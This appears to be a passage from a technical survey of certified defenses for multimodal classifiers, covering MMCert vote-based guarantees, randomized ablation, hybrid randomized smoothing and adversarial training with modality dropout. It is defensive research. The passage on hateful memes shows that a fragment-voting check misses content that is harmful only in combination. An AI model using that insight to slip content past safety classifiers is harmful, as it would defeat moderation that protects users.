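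An older method, randomized ablation, draws from both streams as if they were one. It guaranteed none of the clips, but this comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods, because randomized ablation could not have guaranteed any clip with 100 votes, however good its network was. By the same count, it needs a lead of 0.92. With eight emotions to choose from, even 100 unanimous votes establish only that the leading answer's true share is at least 0.91, at the experiment's confidence level. MMCert reaches the same limit when the attacker alters ten frames in each stream, and its guaranteed accuracy there was also zero. More votes could extend its guarantee to 11 frames per stream, but not to 12, because more than half of the subsets would then contain an altered frame and no lead would be large enough.

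Deleting frames does less harm than altering them. With ten frames deleted from each stream, MMCert still guaranteed correct answers for more than 60% of the clips.

The guarantee applies when an attacker alters a limited number of elements, by any amount. It does not cover a single-stream attack that changes every pixel slightly, because every subset would then contain altered data. Voting over whole streams would cover this attack. With three streams and one stream per vote, the attacker controls only one vote, so a unanimous result is safe. A network trained with modality dropout could produce all three votes, though each would be only as accurate as a single stream allows.

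Voting also fails when the answer depends on a combination of details. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, tried MMCert's approach on about 100 memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together. An existing safety model flagged all of them when given the complete memes. When each vote used half of the text and half of the image, an average of only 12% of votes were for "unsafe", and the method could not guarantee any of the answers. Keeping the whole image and a fifth of the text did not help, nor did the reverse. The safety model had apparently not trained on reduced inputs, which may explain part of the failure, but no training can recover a meaning that is absent from the remaining fragments.

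Delattre and colleagues' own method adds noise to the image and randomly replaces text tokens instead of removing most of the input. It can guarantee that its answer won't change when an attacker alters a few tokens and makes a small change to the whole image, and it did so for some of these memes. The image change it can tolerate shrinks quickly once the attacker can alter even one token.

### Dropping combined with adversarial training

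Nobody appears to have published a test of modality dropout combined with adversarial training. The combination is worth trying because adversarial training alone has not worked well against single-stream attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that training on attacks against one sensor (camera or lidar) made the other less robust, and that training on attacks against both did not significantly improve robustness to an attack on one.

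*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) combined adversarial training with dropping random input features rather than whole streams. It used one-step attacks, which can teach a network to weaken those attacks without becoming robust to better ones. Dropping features reduced this problem in one of four architectures and helped only marginally in the other three.

The closest test with several streams used CRMT, although CRMT strengthens the weaker stream instead of dropping any. With both streams under attack, adding CRMT to adversarial training raised accuracy from 50.7% to 60.2% on Kinetics-Sounds. Accuracy rose only from 59.8% to 60.2% on UCF101, and from 40.9% to 41.4% on VGGSound, another set of video clips with sound.
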